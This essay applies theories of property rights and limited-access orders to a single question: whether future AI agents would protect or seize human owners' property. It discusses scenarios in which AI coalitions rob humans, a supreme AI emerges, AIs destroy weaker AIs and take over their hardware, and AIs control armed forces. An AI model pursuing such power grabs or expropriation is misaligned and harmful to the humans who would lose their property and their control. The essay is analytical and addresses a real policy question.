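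Assadi answered by imagining three kinds of AI, called A, B and C from weakest to strongest. All of them work, but one day nobody will need the A models, and they will live on their savings as the humans do. If AIs have established by then that useless owners lose their property, the A models will be next to lose theirs. They therefore have a reason to defend the humans now. The B models can reason the same way about the day when something better replaces them.

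The rapid replacement of today's models makes this answer more plausible. Each generation of agents would let the retired owners before it keep their property, hoping its successors would do the same for it. Retired agents would have no more power than humans, so the protection would have to come from whichever agents were strongest at the time.

But the agents might not have to retire. Assadi said AIs might keep getting upgrades, and asked why humans couldn't get them too. Filan replied that developers can record an AI's training data and examine its artificial neurons, and could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain for this. Assadi pointed out that a digital copy of a human brain would have some of the same advantages. But an ordinary human shareholder doesn't have them. An AI that could pass its goals and savings to an improved version of itself would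 have much less to fear from a rule against useless owners.

Filan also raised the possibility that AI progress eventually stops. An agent that nothing could improve on would never become obsolete, so it would lose this reason to protect anyone. Protection could fail even earlier if agents knew roughly when progress would stop. The second-last generation would expect the last one to rob it whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by setting a good example, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation back to the present. Assadi answered that which agents are most useful may keep changing even after the science is finished. For instance, an AI that is best at making one children's craze may not be best at making the next. Filan thought it plausible that later AIs would keep making earlier ones obsolete. An end to progress also weakens the argument much less if nobody knows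 when it will come.

Assadi thinks weaker AIs could restrain the best AIs even if the best ones were sure they would never be obsolete. Filan imagined an economy in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, which might cost the best AIs more than they had stolen.

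Filan suggested that the best AIs could get round this by destroying the weaker ones and running copies of themselves on the computers, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, which is easier than wrecking land. He also thought that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the best AIs would just have to replace the ones they destroyed. Filan considered it an open question how hard valuable computers would be to break.

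The best AIs might not need to destroy anyone, because they could offer the weaker AIs part of what they took from human owners, as the ruler in the example did with the northerners. To strike on behalf of human owners, the weaker AIs would have to refuse the offer and trust one another to keep refusing it.

### Other places to draw the line

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if AIs would gain more from some other rule than they would lose by switching to it. He considers three alternatives. Property rights might belong only to a single supreme AI, only to the AIs best at coordinating, or only to AIs.

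Assadi concedes that a single supreme AI would have no reason to spare human property, but in January 2026 he saw only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the sudden leap in ability most likely to produce one. His estimate rests partly on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that do their own research improve faster and faster, and if it is below 1, their progress slows down. Assadi put the chance that r has recently been above 1 at perhaps one half, and called the data behind such estimates extremely noisy. He thought the leap itself was less likely than that because the number of chips would hardly grow in so short a time, and the AIs would have to produce all their own training data.

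Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the same question in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see several ways a single AI could come out on top, though they don't claim this is certain. One AI might make a breakthrough and overpower the rest. Or several AIs might build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competing.

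They also count any number of copies as one AI if the copies don't seriously compete with one another. This makes Assadi's position harder to defend, because slow progress would not rule out such a ruler. A million agents running on the same model and working towards the same end would have only outsiders to fear. In Assadi's argument, having many owners with different goals protects humans, but having many agents doesn't guarantee different goals.

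Even if many separate AIs survive, the best coordinators among them might defend only one another's property. Humans don't respect the property of ants. Assadi, borrowing a point from the writer Katja Grace, thinks this is because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might hire them to clean inside pipes. Humans will be able to understand at least some of AIs' offers. Assadi compares humans to an ice cream seller on a beach, who may not know how Amazon works but whose cart Amazon leaves alone. In the interview, he expected people to keep whatever property rights they could understand, as long as they and the stronger party had grown up under the same system.

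The comparison would be more convincing if Amazon were the ruler. The ice-cream seller can call the police, and Amazon's managers would go to prison if they sent armed men to take the cart. Their restraint shows how a powerful owner behaves under a stronger government.

Filan pressed the comparison with animals further. A pig can't understand a joint-stock company, but in some sense it understands not wanting to die, and people kill pigs anyway, though they might have reasoned that future AIs would learn from how humans treat weaker creatures. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how later AIs might treat them, while AIs in an AI-run economy could hardly avoid thinking about their successors. He added that animals don't respect one another's lives either, so there is no reciprocity. Filan objected that the argument about A, B and C models doesn't depend on that kind of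 reciprocity, because each group spares the weak out of concern for what the strong might do to it later. The objection seems right, but it doesn't answer Assadi's point about foresight.

### Property for AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours. Likewise, one AI could watch another take a human's factory without fearing for its own. The AIs would have no need to declare that slow, weak humans own most of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a declaration to laws that give most of a city's property to mice. The humans in that city would surely end up in charge of the property, though nobody can say exactly how.

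One group can be denied property rights without making everyone else's property less secure. People have taken hens' eggs for thousands of years without putting anyone's house at risk. But hens never held shares under the same law as farmers, and farmers don't expect to end up in the hens' position. If AIs and humans had owned companies together for decades, and AIs expected to become passive owners themselves, AIs would have more reason to worry about the precedent set by robbing humans.

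Assadi sees no strong reason for AIs to side with each other against humans. Most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and AIs and humans might form mixed groups against other mixed groups. He thinks the danger is greatest if humans deny AIs all rights, because every AI would then have the same grievance against the same enemy. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. Letting AIs own property would blur the line between AIs and humans but not remove it. Anyone could still tell a human owner from an AI owner, and the AIs could agree on that distinction without much negotiation.

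A focal point works because it draws a clear line, which is a problem for Assadi's argument. The rule "never take property from an AI" is almost as clear as "never take property from anyone", and a group of AIs would make more money under the AI-only rule.

### Whether AIs could check one another

The rule that protects only AIs appeals to an AI only if it trusts other AIs to follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have ways of establishing this trust that humans lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds for plans to steal. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or supervise the building of a third AI they all trusted to represent their interests. Humans couldn't join such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

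Assadi agrees that AIs will probably coordinate better than humans, but doubts that their difficulties will vanish. Even rational parties fail to reach agreement when they have secrets to protect or can't commit to future behavior. Exchanging source code wouldn't necessarily solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to the AIs that run on them. An AI could hand over every number in its network and the recipient might still not know what the AI would do next year.

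One party could hide a back door in the jointly built third AI, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. A less capable party might not know how to inspect the design, which would put weaker AIs in much the same position as humans. If weaker AIs couldn't check what the strongest AIs had built, they would have good reason to worry that they would be next to lose their property, and that would give humans some allies.

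But even imperfect mutual inspection would hurt human owners if it made AIs confident enough that robbing humans wouldn't lead to robbing AIs. Assadi's objections are strong against the idea that many AIs could act as one, but weaker against the idea that they could keep a simple agreement about whom to rob. Humans have often kept such agreements without being able to read each other's minds. However, AIs can inspect only agents that already exist, and an AI that worries about being obsolete in twenty years needs to know how agents that nobody has built yet will behave.

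### How much added risk is enough

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows where Assadi and his critics disagree. A group of AIs owns property worth 1,000. Other AIs propose to rob the humans, and the group's share of the loot would be 10. Resisting would cost it 20, in lost business or damaged machines, and would stop the robbery. If the robbery goes ahead, the risk that the group later loses everything rises by p. It resists if

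1,000 × p > 10 + 20.

At an added risk of 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50 and the group defends the humans. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and the group takes its share. The two sides could agree on everything else, including how rich and selfish the AIs are, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether the AIs would expect the line between humans and AIs to hold. Mutual inspection would change the outcome if it cut the added risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, even if many doubts remained.

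The humans in this example are also fairly poor. If AIs divide the loot in proportion to what they already own, a group with 1,000 gets a share of 10 only when humans own a hundredth as much as the AIs do. If humans owned a tenth as much, the group's share would be 100, and it would resist only if the added risk were above 12 per cent. If humans owned half as much, the threshold would be 52 per cent. Fear of being next therefore protects humans least while they still own a large part of the economy. It would protect them well only after most of the wealth had already passed to AIs by some other route.

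Patience helps protect owners here, though it did not help the passive owners in Olson's theory. Suppose the group fears losing its property only when it becomes obsolete, ten years from now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1,000 in ten years counts as about 350 today. An added 5 per cent risk of that loss therefore costs the group only about 17, so it lets the robbery happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same risk costs about 45, so the group resists.

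The calculation also assumes that one group's resistance is enough to stop the robbery. If stopping it takes several groups, each will resist only if it expects the others to join in, which is the same problem the northerners faced. Every group might privately put the added risk at 5 per cent and still do nothing.

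## Limited-access orders and property as a privilege of the powerful

Owners who can't count on one another may still be safe if they can put up a fight. North, Wallis and Weingast (2009), in *Violence and Social Orders*, start from the fact that in most societies several people command armed followers, so no one person can order the rest to keep the peace. The powerful keep it because each of them has valuable privileges, including secure property, that a war would destroy. A lord's land is safe because other lords have reason to avoid a fight with him, but his tenants have no such protection of their own.

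Olson treated the ruler as one person with one set of interests. North and colleagues object that this skips the hardest part, which is how anyone comes to control the other people with weapons when no king is strong enough to beat all his generals at once.

### How privileges keep the peace

Two armed leaders who distrust each other can't both disarm, because whoever disarms first may be killed. But they can divide the territory and recognise each other's right to the land, labour and trade in their respective parts. The agreement holds if both earn more in peace than they could expect from attacking, and both know it.

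Suppose two warlords each hold a valley that yields 10 a year. Of that, 3 comes from a monopoly on the salt trade that they enforce together, and a war would end the monopoly for good. The winner would hold both valleys, which would yield 7 each, or 14 in total. If the warlords are equally strong, attacking is worth 7 a year on average, so both prefer the 10 they have. Without the monopoly, peace would also be worth only 7, and war would leave them no worse off on average, except for the cost of fighting.

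The 3 is a rent that exists only because the warlords keep other people out of the salt trade. North and colleagues think that such restrictions enrich the powerful and also give them a reason not to fight. They call a society that works this way a limited-access order. They also call it a natural state, because it has been the usual condition of large societies for thousands of years. They estimated in 2009 that 85 per cent of the world's people still lived in one. The rulers of a limited-access order control who may trade and, above all, who may form an organisation that the authorities will support.

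The same bargain makes property insecure when the balance of strength changes. Suppose one warlord gets better weapons and now has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Attacking is worth 11.2 a year to him, so he will no longer settle for 10. His neighbour can expect only 2.8 from a war, so he does better to hand over 2 and keep 8. Limited-access orders constantly make such adjustments. They break down into violence when the two sides misjudge each other's strength, or when nobody can find a privilege of the right size to transfer.

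An unarmed owner is worse off than either warlord. Suppose a monastery in the hills earns 2 a year and can't defend itself. The warlords can settle their dispute and keep the peace by giving the monastery's income to the stronger one. He then has 12 and his neighbour still has 10, so only the monks lose.

### Fragile, basic and mature orders

North and colleagues sort limited-access orders by the organisations they can support. In a fragile order, the coalition depends on personal ties among a few leaders, and a bad harvest or a leader's death can break it. Such a society can barely sustain a government, let alone a bank. Their examples in 2009 included Haiti, Afghanistan and Somalia.

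A basic order has a lasting government, with settled ways of choosing the next ruler and dividing the taxes, but an organisation survives only if it belongs to the state or has close ties to it. In a mature order, powerful people can also run independent companies and associations, and the courts usually uphold their contracts. Property becomes safer for members of the coalition at each stage. But countries can move backwards, as Germany did in the 1930s when the Nazis forced independent organisations under state control.

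Law in these societies began as a record of who had which privileges. Under the Salic law of the early medieval Franks, killing a free girl cost the killer at most 200 solidi (gold coins), while killing a count cost 600.

An open-access order instead keeps the peace by giving one government control of the army and police, and a party that misuses them can expect to lose office. Entry is open in both business and politics, so new competitors soon erode any rent. North and colleagues counted about 25 such countries, with 15 per cent of the world's population.

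They think these countries are rich mainly because their economies shrink less often and by less. In data for 184 countries between 1950 and 2004, countries with incomes above $20,000 a head, excluding oil states, grew by an average of 3.9 per cent in years when their incomes rose. Poorer countries grew faster in such years, by an average of 5.4 per cent. But incomes rose in 84 per cent of years in the rich countries, compared with 66 per cent in the poorer ones. In years when incomes fell, the average drop was 2.3 per cent in the rich countries and 4.9 per cent in the poorer ones. The pattern fits the theory, but it can't establish the cause because rich and poor countries differ in so many ways.

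### Land and power in medieval England

North and colleagues test their ideas at length on the history of English landholding. After the Norman Conquest of 1066, William I gave estates to his followers in return for military service, and by 1086 about 1,500 people held land directly from him. At first, when one of them died, the land went back to the king, because William needed an able commander on each large estate and the dead man's son might not be one.

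The great families wanted to pass on their estates, and they gradually won the right to do so. In 1100 Henry I promised that heirs could inherit after a fair payment. By the end of the twelfth century, most heirs gained title as soon as the previous holder died, but the king could still hold the greatest lords' land until their heirs had paid. If the heir was a child, the king or another lord ran the estate as guardian and kept the income.

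General rules also began to appear, partly because rulers had to reassure former enemies. Myerson traces the start of English common law, around 1160, to Henry II's need to promise equal treatment to people who had fought on opposite sides of a civil war. A landholder who had recently been thrown off his land could ask a royal court for a jury of twelve neighbours, and get the land back if they agreed he had lost it unjustly.

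This did not stop powerful lords from taking land. Many estates carried conditions that owners had imposed generations earlier, so a lord could often find a weak claim to a neighbour's manor. He would send armed men to seize it, then defend his possession before a jury he had bribed or frightened. Ordinary holders were fairly secure, but at the top of society land tended to move towards families that were gaining power. North and colleagues think this uncertainty was useful to the coalition because it let land ownership adjust to shifts in power. The method sometimes failed badly, as in the fifteenth-century Wars of the Roses.

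The Crown also used other people's property to reward its friends. From 1540 a court sold the guardianship of children who had inherited land. The buyers were usually allies of the king, and they often resold the guardianship to the child's mother. The historian Joel Hurstfield found that the Crown received only about a quarter of what the final buyers paid. When a later head of the court, Robert Cecil, tried to collect more of the money for the Crown, the court's income rose by almost half in the 1590s. But the court lost its support in Parliament, because the powerful had tolerated it for the favours it gave them and had much less use for it once it was run to raise revenue.

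Meanwhile, landowners found ways to avoid these payments. A landowner could transfer the title to several trustees, who held the land for his benefit and then for his heir's. He could add new trustees as old ones died, so the lord could not demand money when the landowner died. The Crown and Parliament tried to stop the practice in 1536, but lawyers soon found a loophole in the statute. In 1660 Parliament abolished the remaining military tenures, and the king lost his right to take back a great lord's land when the lord died.

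By then the royal courts also protected many tenants who could once turn only to their own lord's court. These copyholders, named after the copy of their agreement in the manor's records, had no army and no place in the coalition. North and colleagues cite the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson's view that the common-law judges took up their cases partly to win business from rival royal courts. Competition among courts that mainly served the powerful thus helped the tenants gain secure title.

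### A court where cheating becomes known

A lord's privileges were secure only if the king kept his promises. Myerson's model explains when a king would do so, using rival leaders who recruit captains by promising to reward them after a victory.

In Myerson's main numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger about once every five years. Fighting costs each captain 5. Competition between leaders leads to 30 captains on each side. Each captain receives 2.5 a year, so the ruler's captains together get 75 of the 90.

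A ruler who keeps paying his captains has a future worth 100, after discounting and allowing for the risk of defeat. If he stops paying them, he can keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. If the captains' only response is to stay at home when that challenger comes, the ruler will cheat them, even though he is then certain to lose. If they can depose him at once, cheating is worth nothing, so he pays.

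The captains can act together only if they learn that the ruler has cheated one of them, so he gains from holding a court, where even one courtier's unexplained absence can warn the rest. A ruler who dealt with each captain separately couldn't recruit any against rivals with 30 captains.

Some rulers did terrorise their own courtiers. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who spread so much suspicion that nobody dared to organise against them. He regards such cases as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader. That may be true, but the cases mean that a court protects its members only while they can talk to one another.

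### Protected owners in revolutionary Mexico

Porfirio Díaz ruled Mexico for most of the years from 1876 to 1911. A revolution drove him out, and civil wars, coups and assassinations followed until 1929. If secure property requires a stable government, Mexican business should have collapsed in those years.

Haber, Razo and Maurer argue in *The Politics of Property Rights* that the instability did not cause economic stagnation. This challenges what Ponce Ugolini (2006), reviewing the book, calls the classic view that secure property requires political stability, though stability alone is not enough. In the book's theory, a government can protect property as a private good, for chosen owners only, and its promises to them can remain believable even when the government keeps changing.

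*It's Not Personal, It's Strictly Business*, a review essay, describes "vertical political integration" as one of the book's central ideas. Owners share their profits with people who have political or military power, which gives those people a reason to defend the business. A new president who wants to seize it has to fight them as well as the owner.

The oil industry is the clearest case. Mexico produced about 12.5 million barrels in 1911 and about 193 million in 1921, when it was the world's second-largest producer. From 1914 to 1920, Manuel Peláez, a local landowner with a private army, controlled much of the oil region. He took regular payments from the foreign companies and kept the central government's troops away. The banks had no comparable protector. Successive governments forced them to lend, and in 1916 Venustiano Carranza's government seized their reserves of gold and silver.

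Oil companies had other advantages. Their wells were near the Gulf coast, far from most of the fighting, the First World War raised demand for fuel, and they could hope for help from Washington. Output can also rise for a while without new investment, although a fifteenfold increase required new wells and pipelines. The boom is good evidence that an industry can grow while property in general is insecure, as long as somebody with weapons profits from protecting that industry.

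An economy can thus work with selective property rights, but owners without a protector are left out, and even protected owners face limits. North and colleagues report that long after the revolution, Mexican banks couldn't get courts to enforce land claims clearly enough to support mortgage lending, even when powerful people owned the banks.

### Three conditions for opening access

North and colleagues think a limited-access order must meet three conditions before it can open up. One is the rule of law among the powerful, which means that the same rules apply to every lord and the courts enforce them without favour. This turns the lords' privileges into rights, which are easier to defend because a breach against one lord sets a precedent against all of them.

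The society also needs organisations that outlive their members. Unlike an ordinary partnership, a corporation continues when one of its owners dies. Such organisations are possible only if the state also outlives its rulers, because otherwise each new king may ignore the last one's promises. Louis XIV, for example, confirmed Lille's ancient privileges after conquering the city in 1667, but under Louis XV it had to pay 703,300 livres to have them confirmed again. When the Crown was short of money, it invented new posts in the city's government and made the council borrow money to buy them.

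Finally, a single organisation must control all the armed forces, and civilians must control that organisation. North and colleagues call this the hardest of their ideas to understand. People who give up their own soldiers need some other way to discipline whoever commands the army, such as the power to cut off its funding. If one faction captures the army, tyranny is likely, and groups that can't defend themselves have no reason to believe the faction's promises.

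A powerful family in a country that meets these conditions can safely lend to strangers or buy shares in their companies, and may then gain by letting more people do the same. North and colleagues date the change to roughly 1800 to 1850 in Britain and the United States, and to the period up to 1880 in France. Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on the elite's fear of revolution.

### What sets off the change?

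The theory is vague on this point. North and colleagues say that nothing forces a country that meets the conditions to go further, and by their own account Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of northern Italy seem to have met them without becoming open-access orders. Countries can also meet the conditions to different degrees, so it is easy to decide afterwards that a successful country had met them. North and colleagues concede that the causes of civilians gaining control of the army are "too tangled to sort out neatly".

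They defend their work as a framework for interpreting history rather than a formal model with predictions to test, and say they deliberately built no direction of progress into it. They also admit to taking historical examples out of context. Their account of how limited-access orders work is still much stronger than their account of how those orders end.

Wallis (2008), in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests*, gives one reason new laws alone don't bring about the change. In open-access orders, people will often accept a rule even when it hurts their own side, as Democrats did when the Supreme Court decided the 2000 US presidential election against them. In limited-access orders, powerful organisations reshape the rules to fit their bargains. Kenya's leaders, for instance, created the office of prime minister in 2008 to end the violence after a disputed election. So if a limited-access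 country copies a constitution that protects property, the protection may last only as long as the bargain behind it.

Wallis and North (2013) propose a more definite cause in *Coordination and Coercion*, a rough working draft. Powerful people let a government enforce impersonal rules on them when their own organisations gain more from dealing with one another under such rules than they lose by giving up special treatment. On this account, the government's monopoly of force results from their agreement, whereas Hobbes treated it as the starting point. Their account identifies who has to benefit, but it still doesn't explain why the gains became large enough in Britain around 1800 and not in Florence three centuries earlier.

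### Would AI agents keep the peace at human owners' expense?

AI agents without a common commander would be in the warlords' position. To keep the peace, each group of agents would need an income it would lose in a war. That seems possible if, for example, one group made chips, another ran power stations, and neither could do without the other.

AI agents would have more trouble keeping property in line with strength. An English family usually took decades to rise or fall, while a better model could change the balance among AI agents within months. Each change would call for a new division of wealth, and human owners who couldn't fight would be in the monastery's position. Their property would be the easiest to give to a group that had grown stronger, so peace among the agents might not protect human owners.

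AI agents might meet two of the three conditions more easily than medieval lords did. Agents that traded with one another would want impartial courts, and those that expected a newer model to replace them soon would want companies that could hold their assets afterwards. The remaining condition, control of the armed forces, looks harder. A merchant who gives up his private army can't replace it by himself, but an agent that runs a factory might be able to run a fleet of drones, or copy itself until it had enough pilots. Other agents would therefore find it difficult to know who had really disarmed.

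Even if AI agents met all three conditions, they would secure property only for themselves. A coalition of equals might also be reluctant to admit anyone else. In Myerson's example, a leader with a court recruits 30 captains, but captains who share everything equally form a group of only 18. This is because each newcomer takes a full share rather than the minimum that would make him willing to fight.

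### A privilege for humans, or one rule for all owners

Humans could hold their property as a privilege, perhaps under a treaty that reserved certain land and shares for them. They might win such a treaty while they still controlled something the agents needed. But in a limited-access order, a privilege lasts only as long as its holder has the strength or the allies to keep it. Lille's privileges survived several kings, but the Crown found ways to charge the city for them.

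Human owners might instead pay an armed group of AI agents to protect them, as the oil companies paid Peláez. But Peláez couldn't easily have drilled the wells and sold the oil abroad himself, whereas an AI protector that already ran the humans' mines would lose nothing by keeping all the profits. North and colleagues similarly argue that a ruler's promise to spare the goose that lays golden eggs is believable when its owner is strong and well organised, but not when the owner is a helpless peasant.

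Myerson's theory suggests that the privilege may be a little more secure, because courtiers may turn against a leader who breaks a promise to outsiders if they take it as a sign that he would cheat them too. Myerson thinks this reaction is most natural when the leader has regularly proclaimed the promise while winning their support. If AI agents had built their coalition on repeated promises to respect human property, breaking those promises might damage their trust in one another.

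Alternatively, humans could come under impersonal rules that protect any lawful owner. Wallis and North's argument supports this outcome if AI agents gain a great deal from trading with strangers, since checking who owns each asset would slow trade. The rules would also be harder to break if humans and AI agents owned shares in the same companies. The law treats a company the same way whoever its shareholders are, so anyone who wanted to take only the humans' shares would first have to change the law, though AI rulers could do that.

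Impersonal rules can also cover only a narrow group. In England, "freeholder" was an impersonal category for centuries, but it excluded copyholders from the royal courts. Competition between courts eventually helped copyholders gain access. AI-run courts funded by fees might likewise have reason to accept human clients, who could pay as long as they kept their property.

The date when the rules began to apply to everyone would matter as much as the rules themselves. English land became secure for everyone who held it only after the great families had spent six centuries acquiring it, so the new security protected what they had. Half of the 62 leading landowners in the Parliament of 1640 had descendants or relatives who owned at least 3,000 acres in 1874. Human owners would gain most if AI agents adopted impersonal rules early, before they had used human property to settle their own disputes.

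## Acemoglu and Robinson on inclusive institutions and widely spread power

North and colleagues could not say what finally leads the powerful to give everyone else secure property. Acemoglu and Robinson think the usual reason is fear. An elite shares power when people outside it could otherwise take more by force, and the new rules last if those people stay strong enough to defend them.

### Power on paper and power in practice

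Inclusive economic institutions provide secure property and fair competition for most people, while inclusive political institutions give most people a say in government and place real limits on politicians. Under extractive institutions, the elite's own property may still be quite safe. A sugar planter in the eighteenth-century Caribbean could rely on the courts to protect his estate, and they treated the people he had enslaved as part of it.

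Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, explain how political and economic institutions sustain each other. A constitution gives some people de jure power. Others have de facto power because they can revolt, hire soldiers or stage protests that cost the economy money. The extent of their de facto power depends on their wealth and on whether they can act together. Whichever group has more power overall gets the property rules it wants. Those rules determine who grows rich, and the rich can then shape the next constitution.

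Medieval kings protected their own property and often took other people's, and the resulting wealth let them keep doing so. This pattern ended in England when Atlantic trade and changes in the land market enriched merchants and landowners, who used their money and influence against the Crown in the conflicts that led to the settlement of 1688.

The same reasoning explains why a new law can change little. After the American Civil War, freed slaves in the South gained the vote, but the planters kept most of the land. They used their wealth and a good deal of violence to hold down wages, stop workers from moving away and eventually take the vote back. The South stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains why Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the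 prize, uses the term "captured democracy" for a country where most people can vote but a small elite still controls the economic rules.

### Elites who are afraid of growth

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that selfish elites may block secure property even if it would make the country richer and give them more to tax. Growth may remove them from power, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they have fallen. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. Robinson's earlier model of predatory states applied similar reasoning to roads and other infrastructure. In the 2006 model, the "new technology" that an elite may block can also be a court that enforces merchants' property rights.

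Whether rulers allow a new technology depends on how safe they already feel. Suppose three rulers each earn 10 a year, could earn 15 with the technology, and have a discount factor of 0.9. Nothing can dislodge the first, so the technology raises the value of his rule from 100 to 150, and he allows it. The second is safe for now, but the technology would bring railways and factory towns that give him a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year. That would lower the value of his rule from 100 to about 79, so he blocks it. The third already has a one-in-two chance of losing power each year. If the technology made him popular enough to cut that chance to three in ten, the value of his rule would rise from about 18 to about 41, so he would allow it.

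In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the landed aristocracy in Britain, and later in Germany, felt secure enough to accept industrialization. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary controlled politics but feared losing control, so they resisted industrialization. With Britain's industrial output per head in 1900 set at 100, Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 115 in 1913, Germany from 8 to 85, Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32, and Russia from 6 to 20. The Tsar's government dropped its resistance after losing the Crimean War, and much of the unrest it had feared, including the revolution of 1905, then came from industrial towns.

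These cases fit the theory, but they aren't a strict test of it, because we can't measure how secure a nineteenth-century aristocrat felt. We may end up inferring his sense of security from whether he built railways, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

### Why the poor would not accept a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why rich elites gave poor people the vote when the new voters were likely to tax them. In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In some years a war or a slump gives the poor a chance to revolt. If they revolt, part of the country's capital is destroyed and the poor take the rest. The elite sees the danger and chooses whether to extend the vote, tax itself and give the poor the money, or do nothing. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

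Suppose 10 is the most the elite can hand over in a year. If it taxed itself more heavily, each rich family would move its capital to some less productive use that the state can't tax. The discount factor is 0.9. If the poor could revolt every year, the elite would have to pay every year, and its promise to do so would be worth 10/(1−0.9) = 100. If the poor get a chance only one year in ten, they can count on 10 today and a one-in-ten chance of 10 in each later year. That is worth

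10 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 10)/(1−0.9) = 19.

If a revolt is worth 50 to the poor, they accept the first promise and reject the second. The elite can't improve its offer by promising to pay in quiet years too, because it would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed. But it can extend the vote, and the poor would then set the taxes and collect 10 every year, which is worth 100, so they don't revolt. In this example, paying keeps the elite in power only if the threat returns in at least 44 per cent of years. If the army is so strong that a revolt would gain the poor nothing, the elite doesn't have to offer money or votes.

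The model predicts that a well-organised working class is more likely to get welfare than the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had by far the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while a Prussian oligarchy stayed in control. In Britain and France, where workers were less organised, elites extended the vote.

An elite that could make binding promises would never need to share power. It could promise the poor 10 now and about 4.4 in every later year, which would be worth 50 to them and cost the elite half as much as democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also concludes, from a simpler version of the model, that an elite able to make binding agreements never democratises.

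The figure of 19 also assumes that the poor expect the elite never to give them the vote. If the poor expected to get it at the next crisis, taking 10 now and waiting would be worth about 57, so they would wait. But when that crisis came, the elite would be tempted to delay again. An elite may therefore risk revolution by delaying before it grants the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the paper's main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

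None of this makes large owners safe. In the model, they pay the highest tax the new voters find worth setting. Elites sometimes kept power by redistributing other people's property. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan, where governments alarmed by communism in China redistributed about half of the farmland in South Korea and a quarter in Taiwan. The reforms gave more families secure property but left landlords with less.

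### Did elites give way out of fear?

Britain had riots in most of the years before its first big extension of the vote in 1832. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform raised the electorate to 813,000 in a country of about 24 million. In 1866, after a sharp economic downturn, crowds demanding reform rioted in Hyde Park. The following year Parliament extended the vote again, from 1.4 million people to 2.5 million. Sweden's Conservatives resisted full democracy until late 1918, when revolutions in Russia and Germany and protests at home persuaded them to accept it.

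Later changes in taxes and schooling also fit the theory. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, after Parliament set up a national system of education.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider other explanations for democratisation. Enlightenment ideas about equality had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they don't explain why Sweden and Germany democratised much later than Britain and France. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the reform of 1867 but lost the next election, which counts against the idea that politicians extended the vote to win over the new voters.

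The historical case has weaknesses, though. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Grey, whose words are among their most direct evidence about motives. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) poses a broader challenge by examining every democratisation since 1800. Theories in which rulers choose to share power, from fear of revolution or for another reason, may help explain up to about a third of the cases. In the rest, rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent democracy, and these weakened their hold on power.

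A ruler's mistake matters only if somebody is strong enough to exploit it, so popular power may still have been important in those cases. But people are worse off depending on their ruler's mistakes than being able to make him bargain, especially if future rulers make fewer mistakes.

### Settlers' deaths and today's property rights

Showing that inclusive institutions make countries rich is hard, because rich countries can also afford better courts. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) uses the death rates of early European settlers to try to separate cause from effect. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, few Europeans settled, and the colonisers set up governments to extract gold, sugar or labour. Where Europeans could survive, many settled and built institutions that protected their own property and limited the government.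 If these institutions lasted, and early settlers' death rates affect incomes today only through them, then economists can use differences in those rates to estimate how institutions affect income.

The study measured institutions with a 0-to-10 index of how well countries protected investors against expropriation between 1985 and 1995. By its main estimate, one extra point on the index makes a country about two and a half times as rich. The index rates the danger to foreign investors, so it is only a rough guide to how safe a local farmer's field is.

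In a comment with the same title, Albouy (2012) objected that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample were assigned death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. Albouy also argued that the figures mixed labourers, bishops and soldiers, many of them on campaign, in a way that favoured the theory. When he allowed for these problems, the link between settler deaths and expropriation risk was no longer reliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* that his approach discarded almost 60 per cent of the sample, including all of Latin America, although good information existed on how Europeans fared there. They also said that Albouy had coded military campaigns inconsistently, and that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

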